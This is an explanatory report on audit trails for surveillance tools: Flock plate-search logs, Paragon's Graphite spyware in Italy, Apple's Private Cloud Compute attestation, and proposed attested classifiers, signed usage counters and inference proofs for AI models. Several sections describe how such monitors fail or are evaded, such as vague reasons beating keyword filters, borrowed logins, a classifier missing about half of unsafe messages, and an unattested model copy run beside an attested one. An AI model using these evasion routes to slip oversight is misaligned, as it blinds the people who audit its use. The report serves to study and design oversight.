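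Flock says that each customer owns the data from its cameras and chooses which other agencies may search it. Its chief executive, Garrett Langley, wrote in June 2025, "It is a local decision. Not my decision, and not Flock's decision." Some states add their own limits. A 2023 Illinois law bars agencies from sharing plate data with police investigating out-of-state abortions or undocumented immigrants, and a Washington state law prohibits local police from spending resources on civil immigration enforcement. Flock's role is to make sure its system applies these limits.

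An officer has to enter a reason before each Flock search. The log entry holds the officer's name and agency, the date, the period searched, the plate, the reason, any case number, and how many cameras and camera networks the search covered, according to the University of Washington Center for Human Rights' *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025). The entry does not include the search results. Each agency can download an Organization Audit, which lists its own officers' searches, and a Network Audit, which lists other agencies' searches of its cameras.

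Outsiders have learned most from the Network Audits. The ACLU (American Civil Liberties Union) explains that each search is recorded in the audit of every agency whose cameras it covered, and that about 75% of Flock's police customers share their data nationally. If a Texas deputy searches 6,000 networks, 6,000 agencies receive a record of the search. If the deputy's sheriff refuses to release it, a reporter can use state public-records law to request a copy from another agency, such as one in a small Illinois town. Many police departments have released their audits under these laws.

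The Washington researchers sent requests to 48 agencies and received records from more than 30, but others refused. The city of Sedro-Woolley replied that it had never run the reports, so no records existed. Five other cities argued that audits their staff had never reviewed were not public records. Langley had urged customers to use the audits to check their data sharing, and these replies suggest that several had never done so.

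### What outsiders found

Anonymous researchers obtained the Network Audit of the police in Danville, Illinois, and gave it to the news site 404 Media. 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* reports that the audit contained more than 4,000 searches that local and state police around the country had run for federal agencies or with a possible immigration focus. Officers had given reasons such as "immigration" and "ICE WARRANT". Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal deportation agency, had no contract with Flock, so no one could have inferred these searches from a list of the company's customers.

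In June 2025 Alexi Giannoulias, the Illinois secretary of state, announced an audit of data sharing at a sample of 12 local agencies, according to the television station WAND. In August he reported that Flock had let US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) search Illinois cameras, and he ordered the company to end CBP's access. Axios' *U.S. Customs and Border Protection accesses Illinois license plate data* (2025) describes the access as a violation of the 2023 law. But Newsday notes that Giannoulias did not say CBP had been looking for immigration information. His audit's strongest evidence was about who had searched the cameras, because that evidence does not depend on the reasons officers typed.

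Flock Safety had just paused its pilot programs with CBP and another federal agency. It admitted that it had "communicated poorly" about them and, in *Ensuring Local Compliance* (2025), promised to correct the public record where it had given incomplete information.

The University of Washington researchers compared each agency's list of data-sharing partners with its Network Audit, which shows who searched its cameras. At least eight agencies had directly enabled sharing with the Border Patrol, which is part of CBP. At least ten more police departments had not explicitly authorized sharing with the Border Patrol, but their audits also showed its searches. The Border Patrol ran thousands of searches between May 9 and August 24, 2025.

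The researchers could not tell whether Flock had opened the ten departments' cameras or whether administrators had ticked a single box that allowed national searches. Flock replied in its *Statement in Response to Recent Reports* (2025) that it never shares data without a customer's knowledge or permission, that it had already removed federal agencies from national and statewide searches, and that the researchers had not contacted it. An administrator who ticked the box without understanding it would have given permission in Flock's sense, but many residents would disagree.

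The comparison also showed that the log didn't record whose cameras had been searched. The police in Renton, Washington, had a list of 91 organizations that shared data with them, but their own audit recorded searches across as many as 6,511 networks. The audit gave only the number of networks, not their names.

EFF collected a much larger set of entries, covering more than 12 million searches by over 3,900 agencies between December 2024 and October 2025. It found that more than 50 agencies ran hundreds of searches connected with protests, often giving only "protest" as the reason. Some of these searches had a good explanation. For example, an officer in Arizona was investigating a threat to throw rocks at marchers.

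A 2026 analysis by EFF found many minor uses of Flock. Police at Buford City Schools in Georgia ran more than 375 searches in 15 months to check whether families lived in the school district. These made up over half of their searches, and the district defended them as a way to catch residency fraud. Officers at 26 agencies searched for cars because of noise complaints.

*Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (Rankin and Lauer, 2026) reports that *The Washington Post* found nearly 50 cases in which police officers were charged with or accused of misusing Flock cameras, many for tracking current or former partners. The police department in Savannah, Georgia, fired six employees after an optional Flock audit tool flagged their searches. Campaigners against the technology counted more than 50 agencies or local governments that canceled, suspended or rejected a Flock contract, or turned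 off their cameras, between January and mid-August 2026. Few other checks on government customers have had such clear effects.

### Vague reasons and borrowed logins

About 20% of the searches in EFF's first analysis, or roughly 2.4 million, had a vague reason such as "investigation" or "suspect", while only a few hundred mentioned protests. A vague reason could cover a legitimate search for a murderer or an officer's misuse of the system to find an ex-wife. Outsiders can therefore treat the number of searches labeled with a particular purpose only as a minimum.

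Publicity gives officers a reason to log less detail about their searches. In May 2025, 404 Media reported that a Texas officer had searched nationwide for a woman who had had an abortion, and had logged the reason as "had an abortion, search for female". If he had typed "missing person", nobody outside his department would have noticed. Flock later said it had audited all searches and found no credible case of police using the system to locate women seeking healthcare. The ACLU replied that this meant only that no officer had logged a search that way. 404 Media's *Police Told to Be as Vague as Permissible* reports that after unredacted logs became public, police were advised to keep their reasons as vague as the rules allowed.

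Flock's keyword filters may have made this worse. In June 2025 the company began to block searches of Illinois cameras if the officer's stated reason contained a term that suggested a prohibited purpose. The ACLU's *Despite New Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* (2026) reports that officers soon learned the system would accept "investigation" or even "hehehe". Such a filter stops only officers who are truthful about a prohibited purpose, and it removes evidence, because an officer who rephrases a blocked reason leaves a harmless-looking entry. Senator Ron Wyden negotiated a similar filter for Oregon's cameras in July 2025, but by October he was calling the agreement "meaningless".

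In late 2025, Flock began requiring officers to pick an offense from a menu, which it said would create a stronger audit trail (Thomas 2025, *Policy Pulse*). The menu prevents vague entries like "inv", but an officer who wants to hide the purpose of a search can pick "stolen vehicle". A false menu entry may be harder to spot than a vague one because it looks like any other entry.

The name in the log may also be wrong. The ACLU quotes a text message from an officer on a joint task force who complained that a colleague called Hutch had taken away his access to Flock. Someone using Hutch's account had apparently typed "immigration" and drawn "undue attention" to it. Those searches would all have appeared in the log under Hutch's name. EFF reports that some local police have also lent their logins to federal immigration officers, whose searches would then look like local ones.

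Patterns across many entries can still raise suspicion. In an August 2026 report, the New York privacy group S.T.O.P. (2026) and the civil rights organization LatinoJustice found explicit ICE searches by police in four places in the state. They also found patterns at the State Police and two other agencies suggesting that generic labels might hide more of these searches, though researchers cannot prove this from the log alone.

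A supervisor with access to case files could draw 200 searches at random and check whether each plate appears in the case the officer cited. Outsiders can't do this, because a case number is useless to them without the file. Checking every search isn't feasible even for the police. Cris van Pelt, who runs the campaign site Have I Been Flocked?, estimates that a town that shares its cameras nationally would have to review about 150,000 searches a week. At one minute each, that would take more than 60 full-time employees.

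### Flock cuts what the logs reveal

In September 2025, a Flock guide advised police to consider removing plates, reasons and case numbers from audit logs before releasing them, and to consider charging requesters in advance, according to Have I Been Flocked?'s *How to Request Audit Logs*. At the end of October, Flock let agencies omit the reasons for searches from the audits they publish on their transparency pages. Flock said this gave agencies more control.

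Flock made its biggest change on December 11, 2025, when it removed officers' names and plate numbers from all Network Audits, so even the police whose cameras a search covers can no longer see them. This followed a series of mistakes by police departments, which had released logs without hiding the plates. Van Pelt's site made the data searchable and, by its own count, covers more than 2.3 million plates. Flock told the site's web hosts that the site endangered officers and the public, according to 404 Media's *Police Unmask Millions of Surveillance Targets Because of Flock Redaction Error*. In *Flock Tells Customers to Disable Nationwide Lookup*, van Pelt reports that a Flock executive had written to customers that typed reasons would also be removed from the audits. The site's current guide still lists a reason field, so some form of it appears to remain.

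Flock had a legitimate concern. Officers had pasted names, birth dates and, in one case, a 157-page report on an active murder investigation into the search fields, and Flock had copied this information to thousands of agencies. A suspect could also look up his own plate and learn that the police were looking for him. Van Pelt replies that Flock could have limited the length of the field. That would have kept out whole reports, but not a suspect's plate.

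Despite the redactions, the Washington researchers could still find Border Patrol searches, because the agency's name remains. An officer who is stalking someone would be much harder to find, because the sign is one officer searching for the same plate again and again, and the Network Audit now hides both the officer and the plate. If Flock replaced each officer and plate with a random code that stayed the same across entries, researchers could see the pattern without learning who either person was.

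Even the remaining entries may change between downloads. Van Pelt's *The More the Logs Change, the More the Oversight Stays the Same* compares eight downloads of the public log of West Des Moines, Iowa, from spring 2026. From one download to the next, roughly 3% to 7% of the entries that should have been identical disappeared, and the same number of new ones appeared. Van Pelt, a fierce critic of Flock, says the cause may be innocent, since the system may draw on several databases that are not always all available. He has not confirmed the problem in the fuller Network Audits. Specialized hardware can make changes to a log detectable, but an auditor working from a downloaded spreadsheet has to trust the company that produced it.

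In August 2026 Flock announced stronger internal checks (Langley, 2026, *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*). By the end of the year, every police customer must use software that flags abnormal searches, and Flock will lock out a flagged user until an administrator reviews the case. Officers must also enter a case code, except in emergencies. Langley wrote that reviews of flagged searches had recently been associated with several officers' arrests. The ACLU answered that nobody has independently tested the software, so it might be catching 95% of abusers or 5%.

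These changes mainly help police supervisors, who may not want to find anything. Flock also cut the default period for keeping plate data from 30 days to seven, though existing customers keep their current periods. The shorter period protects drivers but makes later audits harder. The log never recorded search results, and after a week a reviewer may be unable to rerun the search to see what the officer saw.

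### Paragon's spyware in Italy

Paragon's main product, Graphite, breaks into phones and gives a government access to the messages on them. Its executive chairman, John Fleming, said in February 2025 that the company's terms explicitly forbid the "illicit targeting" of journalists and other civil society figures. A government can argue that spying approved by its own officials is not "illicit", so the word gives the customer some leeway, as "intentionally" does in OpenAI's surveillance clause.

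On January 31, 2025, WhatsApp notified about 90 people, including journalists and activists, that Paragon's spyware had targeted them. The attackers had sent a PDF file through a group chat, and the phone processed it without the owner tapping anything. Several of those notified were Italian, including Francesco Cancellato, editor of the news site Fanpage, and Luca Casarini and Beppe Caccia of the sea-rescue group Mediterranea. Nobody in the Italian government had told them. They found out because the attack passed through WhatsApp's systems, and WhatsApp detected it and chose to warn them.

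Citizen Lab, a research laboratory at the University of Toronto, then examined the phones. It found a trace that WhatsApp linked to Paragon on Casarini's and Caccia's phones. It found none on Cancellato's, but warned that Android phones keep such records inconsistently, so the lack of a trace did not show that the attack had failed. In June 2025 it reported that Graphite had infected the iPhones of Ciro Pellegrino, another Fanpage journalist, and of a prominent European journalist who chose to remain anonymous. The same Apple messaging account had contacted both phones, so Citizen Lab concluded that a single Paragon customer, which it could not identify, had targeted both journalists.

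Someone with access to the log could have answered that question. According to Copasir, the Italian parliament's intelligence oversight committee, each operator of Graphite has to log in, and each use leaves a detailed record on a server that the customer controls. The customer cannot delete the record and Paragon cannot read it. This design works well for an auditor, but it makes it hard for Paragon to enforce its terms, because Paragon has to ask the customer for evidence of the customer's own misconduct.

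In June 2025, Paragon told the Israeli newspaper *Haaretz* that it had offered the Italian government and parliament a way to determine whether anyone had used its system against Cancellato. Italy declined, which left Cancellato without an answer. Paragon said it had ended its contracts in Italy because of the refusal, but Copasir described the end of the contracts as a joint decision. The department that coordinates Italy's intelligence agencies said that letting a foreign company run such a check would have endangered national security. Few intelligence agencies would let a supplier read a list of their targets, but the government could have proposed another examiner, such as an Italian judge with technical help.

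In a report published a few days earlier, Copasir confirmed that Italy's intelligence agencies had targeted Casarini and Caccia, but it found the surveillance lawful. It reasoned that the agencies had watched the men because they were suspected of helping irregular migration, not because they were human rights activists. According to Rijtano (2026), in *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware*, the two men dispute this, as does David Yambio, another activist whom the agencies had watched. If a customer can treat an activist's main activity as a separate reason to spy on him, a ban on targeting activists protects very few of them.

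Copasir found no evidence that the intelligence agencies had targeted Cancellato. They may well not have, since another Paragon customer could have done it. Copasir had a better basis for its conclusion than any journalist because it could question the agencies and examine their records. But the public has to rely on the committee's account of what those records contained.

Prosecutors in Rome are still investigating. Paragon had not answered requests that Italian magistrates sent through Israel, according to *Spyware Graphite, Paragon non risponde alla magistratura italiana* (Violante, 2026). The company had apparently been more willing to examine the log when its reputation was in immediate danger.

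In November 2026 the German sea-rescue group Sea-Watch announced that spyware had infected the phone of its Italian spokeswoman, Giorgia Linardi, in 2021 and monitored her for at least two months. Two independent examinations confirmed the infection but did not identify the software, according to Il Post's *L'ong Sea-Watch dice che la sua portavoce in Italia è stata spiata* (2026). *Der Angriff auf uns ist Teil eines Angriffs auf die Demokratie* (Biselli, 2026) reports that the spyware apparently differed from the programs used in earlier known cases against sea-rescue activists. Sea-Watch has filed a complaint against unknown persons and wants the Rome prosecutors to add it to the Paragon investigation.

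### What a phone can prove

Evidence from a phone has a great advantage over a government's log because the victim owns it. No agency can classify it, and an independent laboratory can publish what it finds. In July 2026, Citizen Lab's *Espionage Against the European Parliament* (2026) showed from phone evidence that someone had used Pegasus, a rival product to Graphite, to hack Stelios Kouloglou while he was a member of the European Parliament serving on its inquiry into spyware.

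But the phone rarely shows who ordered the surveillance or why. Greece has gone further than other European countries. In February 2026 a court there convicted four executives linked to Intellexa, the company behind the Predator spyware. Thanasis Koukakis, a journalist spied on with Predator, had waited almost five years for a ruling. The executives' sentences are on hold while they appeal, and nobody has publicly identified who ordered the surveillance. In Spain and Hungary, victims told Rijtano that the authorities had cited national security and refused them even basic information.

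| Record | Who holds it | Who can examine it | What outsiders cannot learn from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock's Network Audit | Every agency whose cameras a search covered | Anyone who obtains it under a state records law | Whether the stated reason was true |
| Graphite's log | The intelligence agency | The agency and, in Italy, a parliamentary committee | Its contents, unless the government releases them |
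| Traces of spyware on a phone | The victim | Any laboratory the victim trusts | Which agency ordered the attack, and why |
| Query log of an AI model on a classified network | The agency, and sometimes the provider | People with clearance and a need to know | Its contents, and often whether it exists |

Whether the records were secret mattered more than how good they were. Flock's log has many one-word reasons for searches and many borrowed logins, yet it revealed thousands of questionable searches. Graphite's log seems to have been much harder to tamper with, but after almost two years the public still does not know who targeted Cancellato.

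### Would an AI model leave a trace?

The citizen in the phone-location file is in a worse position than Cancellato. Graphite had to run on its target's phone and reached it through WhatsApp, which had no contract with Italy's intelligence agencies to lose. When the analyst has a model search a file her agency bought from a broker, the search doesn't involve the citizen's phone, and no other company sees an attack. The citizen could buy the same file and find his own movements in it, but that would prove only that the agency could have tracked him.

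Models sometimes leave traces in the text they generate. In May 2025, reporters noticed that a White House report on children's health cited studies that did not exist, and that some of its web links contained a marker that OpenAI's software adds to references. They could find these signs because the government had published the report. Outsiders can't check an analyst's summary of ten thousand people's movements in the same way, because it stays in a classified file.

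The citizen may feel the consequences, such as being pulled aside for questioning at the border, but he cannot tell whether a model, a tip or chance led to them. If prosecutors charge him, his lawyer can ask how investigators found him. Even a trial may not reveal the model's role, because American investigators have sometimes hidden a sensitive source by obtaining the same evidence another way. The most likely source of evidence outside the agency is the provider's usage and billing records, like those that helped Microsoft confirm what Unit 8200 was doing.

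Public-records requests are more promising where local police use a model under an unclassified contract. The department could log each prompt with the officer's name and a case number, and reporters could request the logs as they did with Flock's. Prompts would need heavier redaction than plate searches, because an officer might paste in a whole witness statement. Before signing the contract, a city council still has bargaining power over the supplier, so it could decide then what the department must keep and release.

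For secret uses, the government itself would have to tell the citizen. In 2023 the European Parliament recommended that member states notify people they had placed under surveillance. Saskia Bricmont, who served on its spyware inquiry, told Rijtano that neither the governments nor the European Commission had acted on its recommendations. A similar duty for AI would need to specify whom to notify. A single request can cover ten thousand people, and telling all of them would alarm many whose records no human read. A narrower rule could require governments to notify only the people whom the model singled out by name or phone number, once secrecy is no longer necessary.

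## Apple's Private Cloud Compute and the limits of technical attestation

Outsiders can trust Flock's log, or the one inside Graphite, only as far as they trust the company or agency that keeps it. Remote attestation, in which a computer's hardware signs a statement of what software it is running, can replace some of that trust. Apple uses it in Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) reports that hundreds of millions of people use these servers.

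Apple promises that its Private Cloud Compute servers use a person's data only to answer their request, then delete it, and that even Apple's staff cannot read it. A company could easily break such a promise without anyone noticing. Apple designed the system so that the user's device checks part of the promise before it sends anything.

### How an iPhone checks a server

Suppose a user asks her phone to summarize a long email. The design that the company published in 2024, Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, works roughly like this:

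1. When a server starts, its hardware accepts only software that Apple has signed, and it measures each piece. The measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the code. Changing one character of the code gives a different hash.
2. The server's hardware signs the hashes with a key that depends on a secret inside its security chip.
3. Apple lists the hashes of every release in a software transparency log. The log is public and append-only, so Apple can add entries but cannot remove one without detection.
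4. The phone compares the server's signed hashes with the log. If they match a listed release, it encrypts the email so that only servers it has checked can open it. If they don't match, it sends nothing.
5. The server writes the summary, returns it and deletes the email.

Apple signs its own software, so without the log it could sign a special version that kept copies of emails, perhaps under a secret government order, and phones would accept it. Because phones reject any version that is not in the log, Apple would have to list a special version publicly. However, Apple has up to 90 days after listing a release to publish the software itself, so a bad release could run for weeks before researchers could examine it.

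Apple also tries to stop anyone from targeting a particular user. Requests pass through another company's relay, which hides the phone's IP address, and the system that assigns requests to servers receives no information identifying the user. As a result, an attacker who controlled a few servers could not direct a particular person's requests to them.

### What researchers can inspect

According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, the company gives researchers the compiled software of each release, tools for running it on their own Macs, and the source code of some security-critical parts. Apple also pays people who find flaws, with a top reward of $1 million for taking control of a server remotely and up to $100,000 for making a server run code that the attestation does not cover.

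Researchers cannot fully confirm that the software running on Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers matches its source code. Apple publishes only part of the source, and its builds are not reproducible, meaning outsiders cannot compile the source themselves and get the same hash as Apple's build. They have to study the compiled software instead, which is slow.

Dittmar and colleagues tested the live system. To use the service, a device presents a token, a digital pass carrying Apple's signature. The researchers replaced the signature with zeros. Apple's published source code contains a check that should reject such a token, but the server answered anyway, so the check was apparently switched off. The researchers reported this and several other flaws to Apple, which clarified its documentation but left the checks as they were.

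The immediate risk was small, because an attacker would still have needed a second, valid token. But the finding matters for usage limits, because an AI provider could publish source code that includes a surveillance classifier and then run a build with the classifier turned off. A device's hash check would still pass, because the server's hash and the logged hash would both match the build that was actually running.

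Users also have to trust Apple because it designs the original servers' chips, issues each server's certificate, and writes the phone software that checks the servers. An outside observer monitors the inspection of new servers, and an accounting firm examines how Apple sets them up and protects them. Apple publishes the firm's reports quarterly, including one for the year ending April 30, 2026, but they give no assurance about the AI services that run on the servers.

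### Apple's move into Google's data centers

Until 2026, Private Cloud Compute ran only on Apple's hardware in Apple's data centers. On June 8, 2026, the company announced that it would also use Google's. *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* (Stan, 2026) reports that the new version of Siri, Apple's voice assistant, runs on a custom version of Google's Gemini model and on NVIDIA chips.

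Apple therefore had to protect data on machines that another company owns. It relies partly on confidential computing, in which the hardware isolates part of a computer so that even the operator cannot read what runs there. Intel, NVIDIA and Google supply the chips. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, phones will still accept only software that Apple has approved, and Apple keeps an append-only ledger of every Google machine in the system. For the most sensitive components, the attestation needs signatures from at least two independent vendors, so a single dishonest or compromised chipmaker could not fake it.

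The announcement also said the Google machines would get the full set of protections only gradually over a summer preview period. Apple promised to publish all the software, give researchers access to live servers, and release an updated security guide later in the year.

### A promise to the user and a limit on the customer

Apple's system works because the person the promise protects owns the device that checks it. If the check fails, her phone doesn't send the email. The analyst's computer could run the same check before sending the phone-location file, but her agency may not want the check to succeed. The citizen whose data is in the file has no device in the exchange, so she can't withhold the data.

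The two cases also differ in who needs the evidence. Apple only needs to let each phone check the server it is about to use. An AI provider that claims to enforce a limit on a government agency has to convince the public, which will never connect to the server. The agency may prefer that no outsider sees any proof, and it can refuse to install the software needed to produce it.

A provider could gain something like the phone's power to refuse by controlling the keys to its model. *Confidential Inference Systems*, published in June 2025 by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, describes a design in which hardware measures each stage of a server's start-up. A separate key server releases keys only if the measurements are right (noze, *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*). The provider could encrypt the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and tie the key to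 software that includes the classifier. An agency that removed the classifier would then be unable to decrypt the model.

Anthropic presented this work as an early sketch for protecting model weights and users' data, not as a way to police customers. The Pentagon would probably see a provider-held key as the kill switch it fears. The provider could reduce that worry by handing over the key once, at installation, with no power to withdraw it. The agency would then need a new key only to run different software.

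### A signed counter for usage limits

A version of Apple's method for usage limits could work as follows:

1. The provider publishes the hash of its serving stack, the software that takes in requests and returns answers. The hash covers the classifier, the classifier's settings and a counter.
2. When the agency's server starts, its hardware measures the stack and signs the hash.
3. The counter adds up requests and blocks. Every day the hardware signs the totals together with the hash, the date and a serial number.
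4. An independent party checks the signatures, compares the hash with the published one, looks for missing serial numbers, and publishes monthly totals.

The counter reveals nothing about what anyone asked. Apple's servers already release a small set of pre-approved, audited measurements while keeping requests secret, so it is possible to do both. If a customer will not accept a classifier that can block requests, the counter could record flags instead of blocks.

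Suppose the November report shows 1.2 million requests, 900 blocks and 30 daily statements that all carry the same hash. The public would know that one version of the software, with one set of filter settings, handled all the counted requests. If the provider had loosened the filter on November 12 at the agency's request, the statements from that day on would carry a new hash. Outsiders would have a dated record of changes like those Google has reportedly agreed to make for the Pentagon.

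This works only if the settings are part of what the hardware measures. If the stack loads its settings from a separate file after start-up, someone could change the file without changing the hash. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), which proposes attestation for software that helps assess grant applications, describes a successful check as evidence that a machine "was launched with" approved software, so the software itself has to prevent later changes.

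The hardware could also sign a fingerprint of each request and answer, with random data mixed in so that nobody could guess the contents. The public couldn't interpret these fingerprints, but an inspector with a security clearance could later compare them with the agency's query log to detect any deleted or rewritten entries.

| Claim | Would the signed report prove it? | What else an auditor would need |
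|---|---|---|
| This code answered the counted requests | Yes, if the hardware is sound | Nothing |
| Nobody changed the filter during the month | Yes, if the hash covers the settings | A review of how the software loads its settings |
| The classifier recognizes mass surveillance | No | Test requests |
| The analyst's stated purpose was true | No | Her case files |
| No second copy of the model runs without the classifier | No | Control of the model's keys, or an inventory of the agency's systems |

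The problem in the last row is the hardest to fix. An agency could send its ordinary work through the attested copy and its questionable work through an unattested one, and the published report would still look good. Tying the model's keys to the attested software would help, but it would not stop the agency from using a different company's model.

### A filter that runs and still misses half

In the closest trial to this sketch, Jin, Duan and colleagues put an open-source safety filter in a sealed environment on Amazon's cloud and routed an AI agent's requests and answers through it (*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, 2026). The hardware signed the filter's hash together with a hash of each request and answer, so users could confirm that the filter had processed a particular exchange.

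The researchers then tried to fool the check by changing a line of the filter's code 10 times, altering the signed statement 100 times and altering the agent's answer 100 times. The check caught every attempt. The system ran 25% to 38% slower than an ordinary one, and producing each signature took about a tenth of a second. The server cost 18.5 times as much per hour as the smallest one that could have run the agent unprotected, but still only 19 cents.

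The filter performed much worse than the proof. Llama Guard 3, a classifier from Meta, caught 54% of the unsafe messages in the test, and 41% of the messages it flagged were safe. If a surveillance classifier had the same error rates and analysts sent 1,000 forbidden requests, it would block 540 of them and about 375 innocent ones. The signed report would show about 915 blocks, but not the 460 forbidden requests that went through. A classifier built for this purpose might do much better, but the signature would not show whether it did. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising their method as proof of safety.

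The filter also had to be public so that users could judge it, but a dishonest developer can practice against a public filter until he finds wording that gets past it. A government analyst could do the same with a public surveillance classifier. A provider would therefore want to keep its classifier secret, but then the public would have a hash of software that it could not read.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way around this. The developer loads an encrypted model into a sealed environment, and an auditor loads encrypted test questions. Neither sees the other's material. The hardware runs the test and signs the score together with hashes of the model and the test, and the result goes into a public log. Users can later confirm that the model answering them is the one that was tested.

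An auditor could use this to test a classifier on 500 realistic surveillance requests that the provider has never seen. If the classifier caught 430, the log would show a score of 86% beside the classifier's hash, and the daily statements from the classified network would show whether the same classifier was running there. The public would learn much more from the score and the counter together than from either alone. Writing good test requests would still take someone who knows how analysts work, and the test would have to include jobs split into small, harmless-looking pieces.

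The prototype was slow and expensive because it ran on ordinary processors instead of the graphics chips that AI models normally use. Processing 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) cost $5.80, compared with 12 cents on a graphics chip. The prototype also needed a compressed version of a small model, which answered 51.4% of questions correctly on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the full version. Schnabl and colleagues expect graphics chips that support confidential computing to cut the overhead to as little as fivefold. Software should be less of an obstacle because, as MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* points out, newer systems can seal off a whole virtual machine without rewriting the programs inside.

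### Checking which model answered

A provider that trains its model to refuse certain work has another reason to want technical proof, because it cannot know whether an agency is running that version or one altered to refuse less. Researchers have developed two ways to check, without relying on sealed hardware, which model produced an answer.

One method checks statistically whether a provider is running the model it claims to run. A model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, and small differences between computers add more variation, so the same request can produce different answers. In *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), the checker reran the model with the same random numbers as the provider, and more than 98% of the tokens then matched. The method was tested against a provider that secretly used a cheaper version of the model, with weights stored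 less precisely. Given 300 tokens from this provider and 300 from an honest one, it told them apart more than 99.9% of the time. It was less reliable at detecting subtle changes when the checker and provider used different hardware.

Such a test can also lead to a false accusation against an honest provider. *CertClaim* (2026), which concerns AI coding services, points out that this could end a contract or start a legal investigation. It therefore requires the chance of a false accusation to stay below a limit fixed in advance, whichever approved configuration the provider uses. With a limit of 1% and one test a month, an honest provider would be falsely accused at most about once every eight years on average.

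To use the statistical method, a checker needs the model's weights, the full request and the random numbers. A cleared auditor working with the provider might get all three for a classified deployment, but a member of the public would not.

The other approach is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a computation was done correctly while keeping chosen parts of it secret. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2, 2026) introduced FlashProve, a system that lets a provider commit publicly to a model and then prove that this model produced a particular answer. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could also help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

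The main problem is the computing time that proofs require, though it is falling quickly. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that in 2024 a system called zkLLM needed more than 13 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters (weights) had processed 2,048 tokens. The survey also lists a commercial system, Attestable, that handles 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one graphics chip. That is about 20 times as fast per token for a model more than twice the size, although the two systems used different hardware and security settings.

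Some systems save time by proving less. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) checks only a sample path through the model's calculations. It commits to a whole run in 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove a run on the same model. Song (2026) also uses samples in *FlashProve-Next*, and reports that at the default settings a provider could skip almost half of the computation, or replace almost half of the words in an answer, and still pass. Lowering that tolerance to 10% would make the proof take 6.6 times as much work.

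| Method | What a passed check shows | Measured cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attested filter (Jin and colleagues) | This filter processed this exchange | 25% to 38% slower | The filter missed 46% of unsafe messages |
| Attested test (Schnabl and colleagues) | This model earned this score | $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, against $0.12 | Tested only on a small, compressed model |
| Statistical check (Karvonen and colleagues) | The answer fits the claimed model | One rerun by the checker | The checker needs the model and the request |
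| Full proof (FlashProve) | The committed model gave this answer | 71 to 93 times as long as the model takes to read the text | Proves a simplified version of the model's arithmetic |
| Sampled proof (Song) | Most of the computation was correct | 450 seconds for an answer from a very small model | Tolerates errors in almost half of the work by default |

None of these methods can determine whether a request was forbidden. But a classifier is also a model, often a fairly small one, so a provider could prove that the classifier had screened a request instead of proving the main model's whole answer. *Sable* (2026), which describes a competing system, puts FlashProve's proving time at 0.56 trillionths of a second per active parameter and token. At that rate, proving that an 8-billion-parameter classifier had read a 1,000-token request would take about 4.5 seconds. Proving a million requests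 a day would require about 52 graphics chips running continuously, and proving a random 1% of them would take about half of one chip's time. These estimates are rough because Anthropic measured FlashProve on a much larger model, but they suggest that computing time need not rule out such proofs for classifiers.

### When privacy blinds the provider

AI companies are adopting confidential computing mainly to assure customers that nobody else can read their data. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on November 25, 2026, that a small group of customers was testing a feature called Private Inference. The feature isolates a customer's data while the model runs. A companion product automates safety reviews so that OpenAI's staff never see the content.

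Anthropic announced a related service in September. It stores data in the customer's own cloud account, under the customer's own keys, and sends any warnings from automated monitoring straight to the customer. This makes sense for a bank that wants to catch an employee misusing the model. But if a government agency used the service and its leaders had approved a forbidden use, the warning would go to those leaders.

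*Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, predicts that designs like these will become the normal way to use AI, and notes that neither the provider nor a subpoena can reach users' requests. A provider that adopts such a design for its government customers can no longer see how they use the model. It could keep some ability to enforce its limits by building the signed counter into the sealed software, which would send the provider the totals but not the requests.

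A plan by the Canadian AI company Cohere would make such a counter easier to check. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that the company sells a service that hides customers' data even from Cohere itself, and that it intends to publish the full serving software so that independent auditors can confirm that the software does not log or leak anything. Auditors could read the same code to confirm that it counts every request.

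But sealed hardware does not guarantee a trustworthy service. In November 2026 the reseller OpenRouter cut off three AI providers after the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for anyone who used them. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that one of the three was apparently Phala, which runs models only in sealed environments. The disconnection does not establish that Phala's hardware failed, but Moore's test examined what happened to the secrets, which a signature on the software cannot show.

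### Who holds the machines

Researchers have shown that hardware attestation can fail against someone with physical access to the machine. An attacker would have to break into the buildings that house Apple's servers to get that access, but on a classified network the customer may own the building, employ the guards and decide who can touch the hardware.

Vendors say much the same in their own documents. NVIDIA's white paper on confidential computing for its H100 chip lists "sophisticated physical attacks" among the threats it does not cover, according to noze. Cohere's *Security Model* says that attacks requiring deep physical access remain a risk, and that whoever operates the infrastructure can stop or restart the system. Apple plans for attackers with physical access to its servers. It photographs components at high resolution, seals each server with a tamper switch, and spreads requests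 so that one compromised machine exposes few users. These measures depend on Apple or a trusted partner controlling the building.

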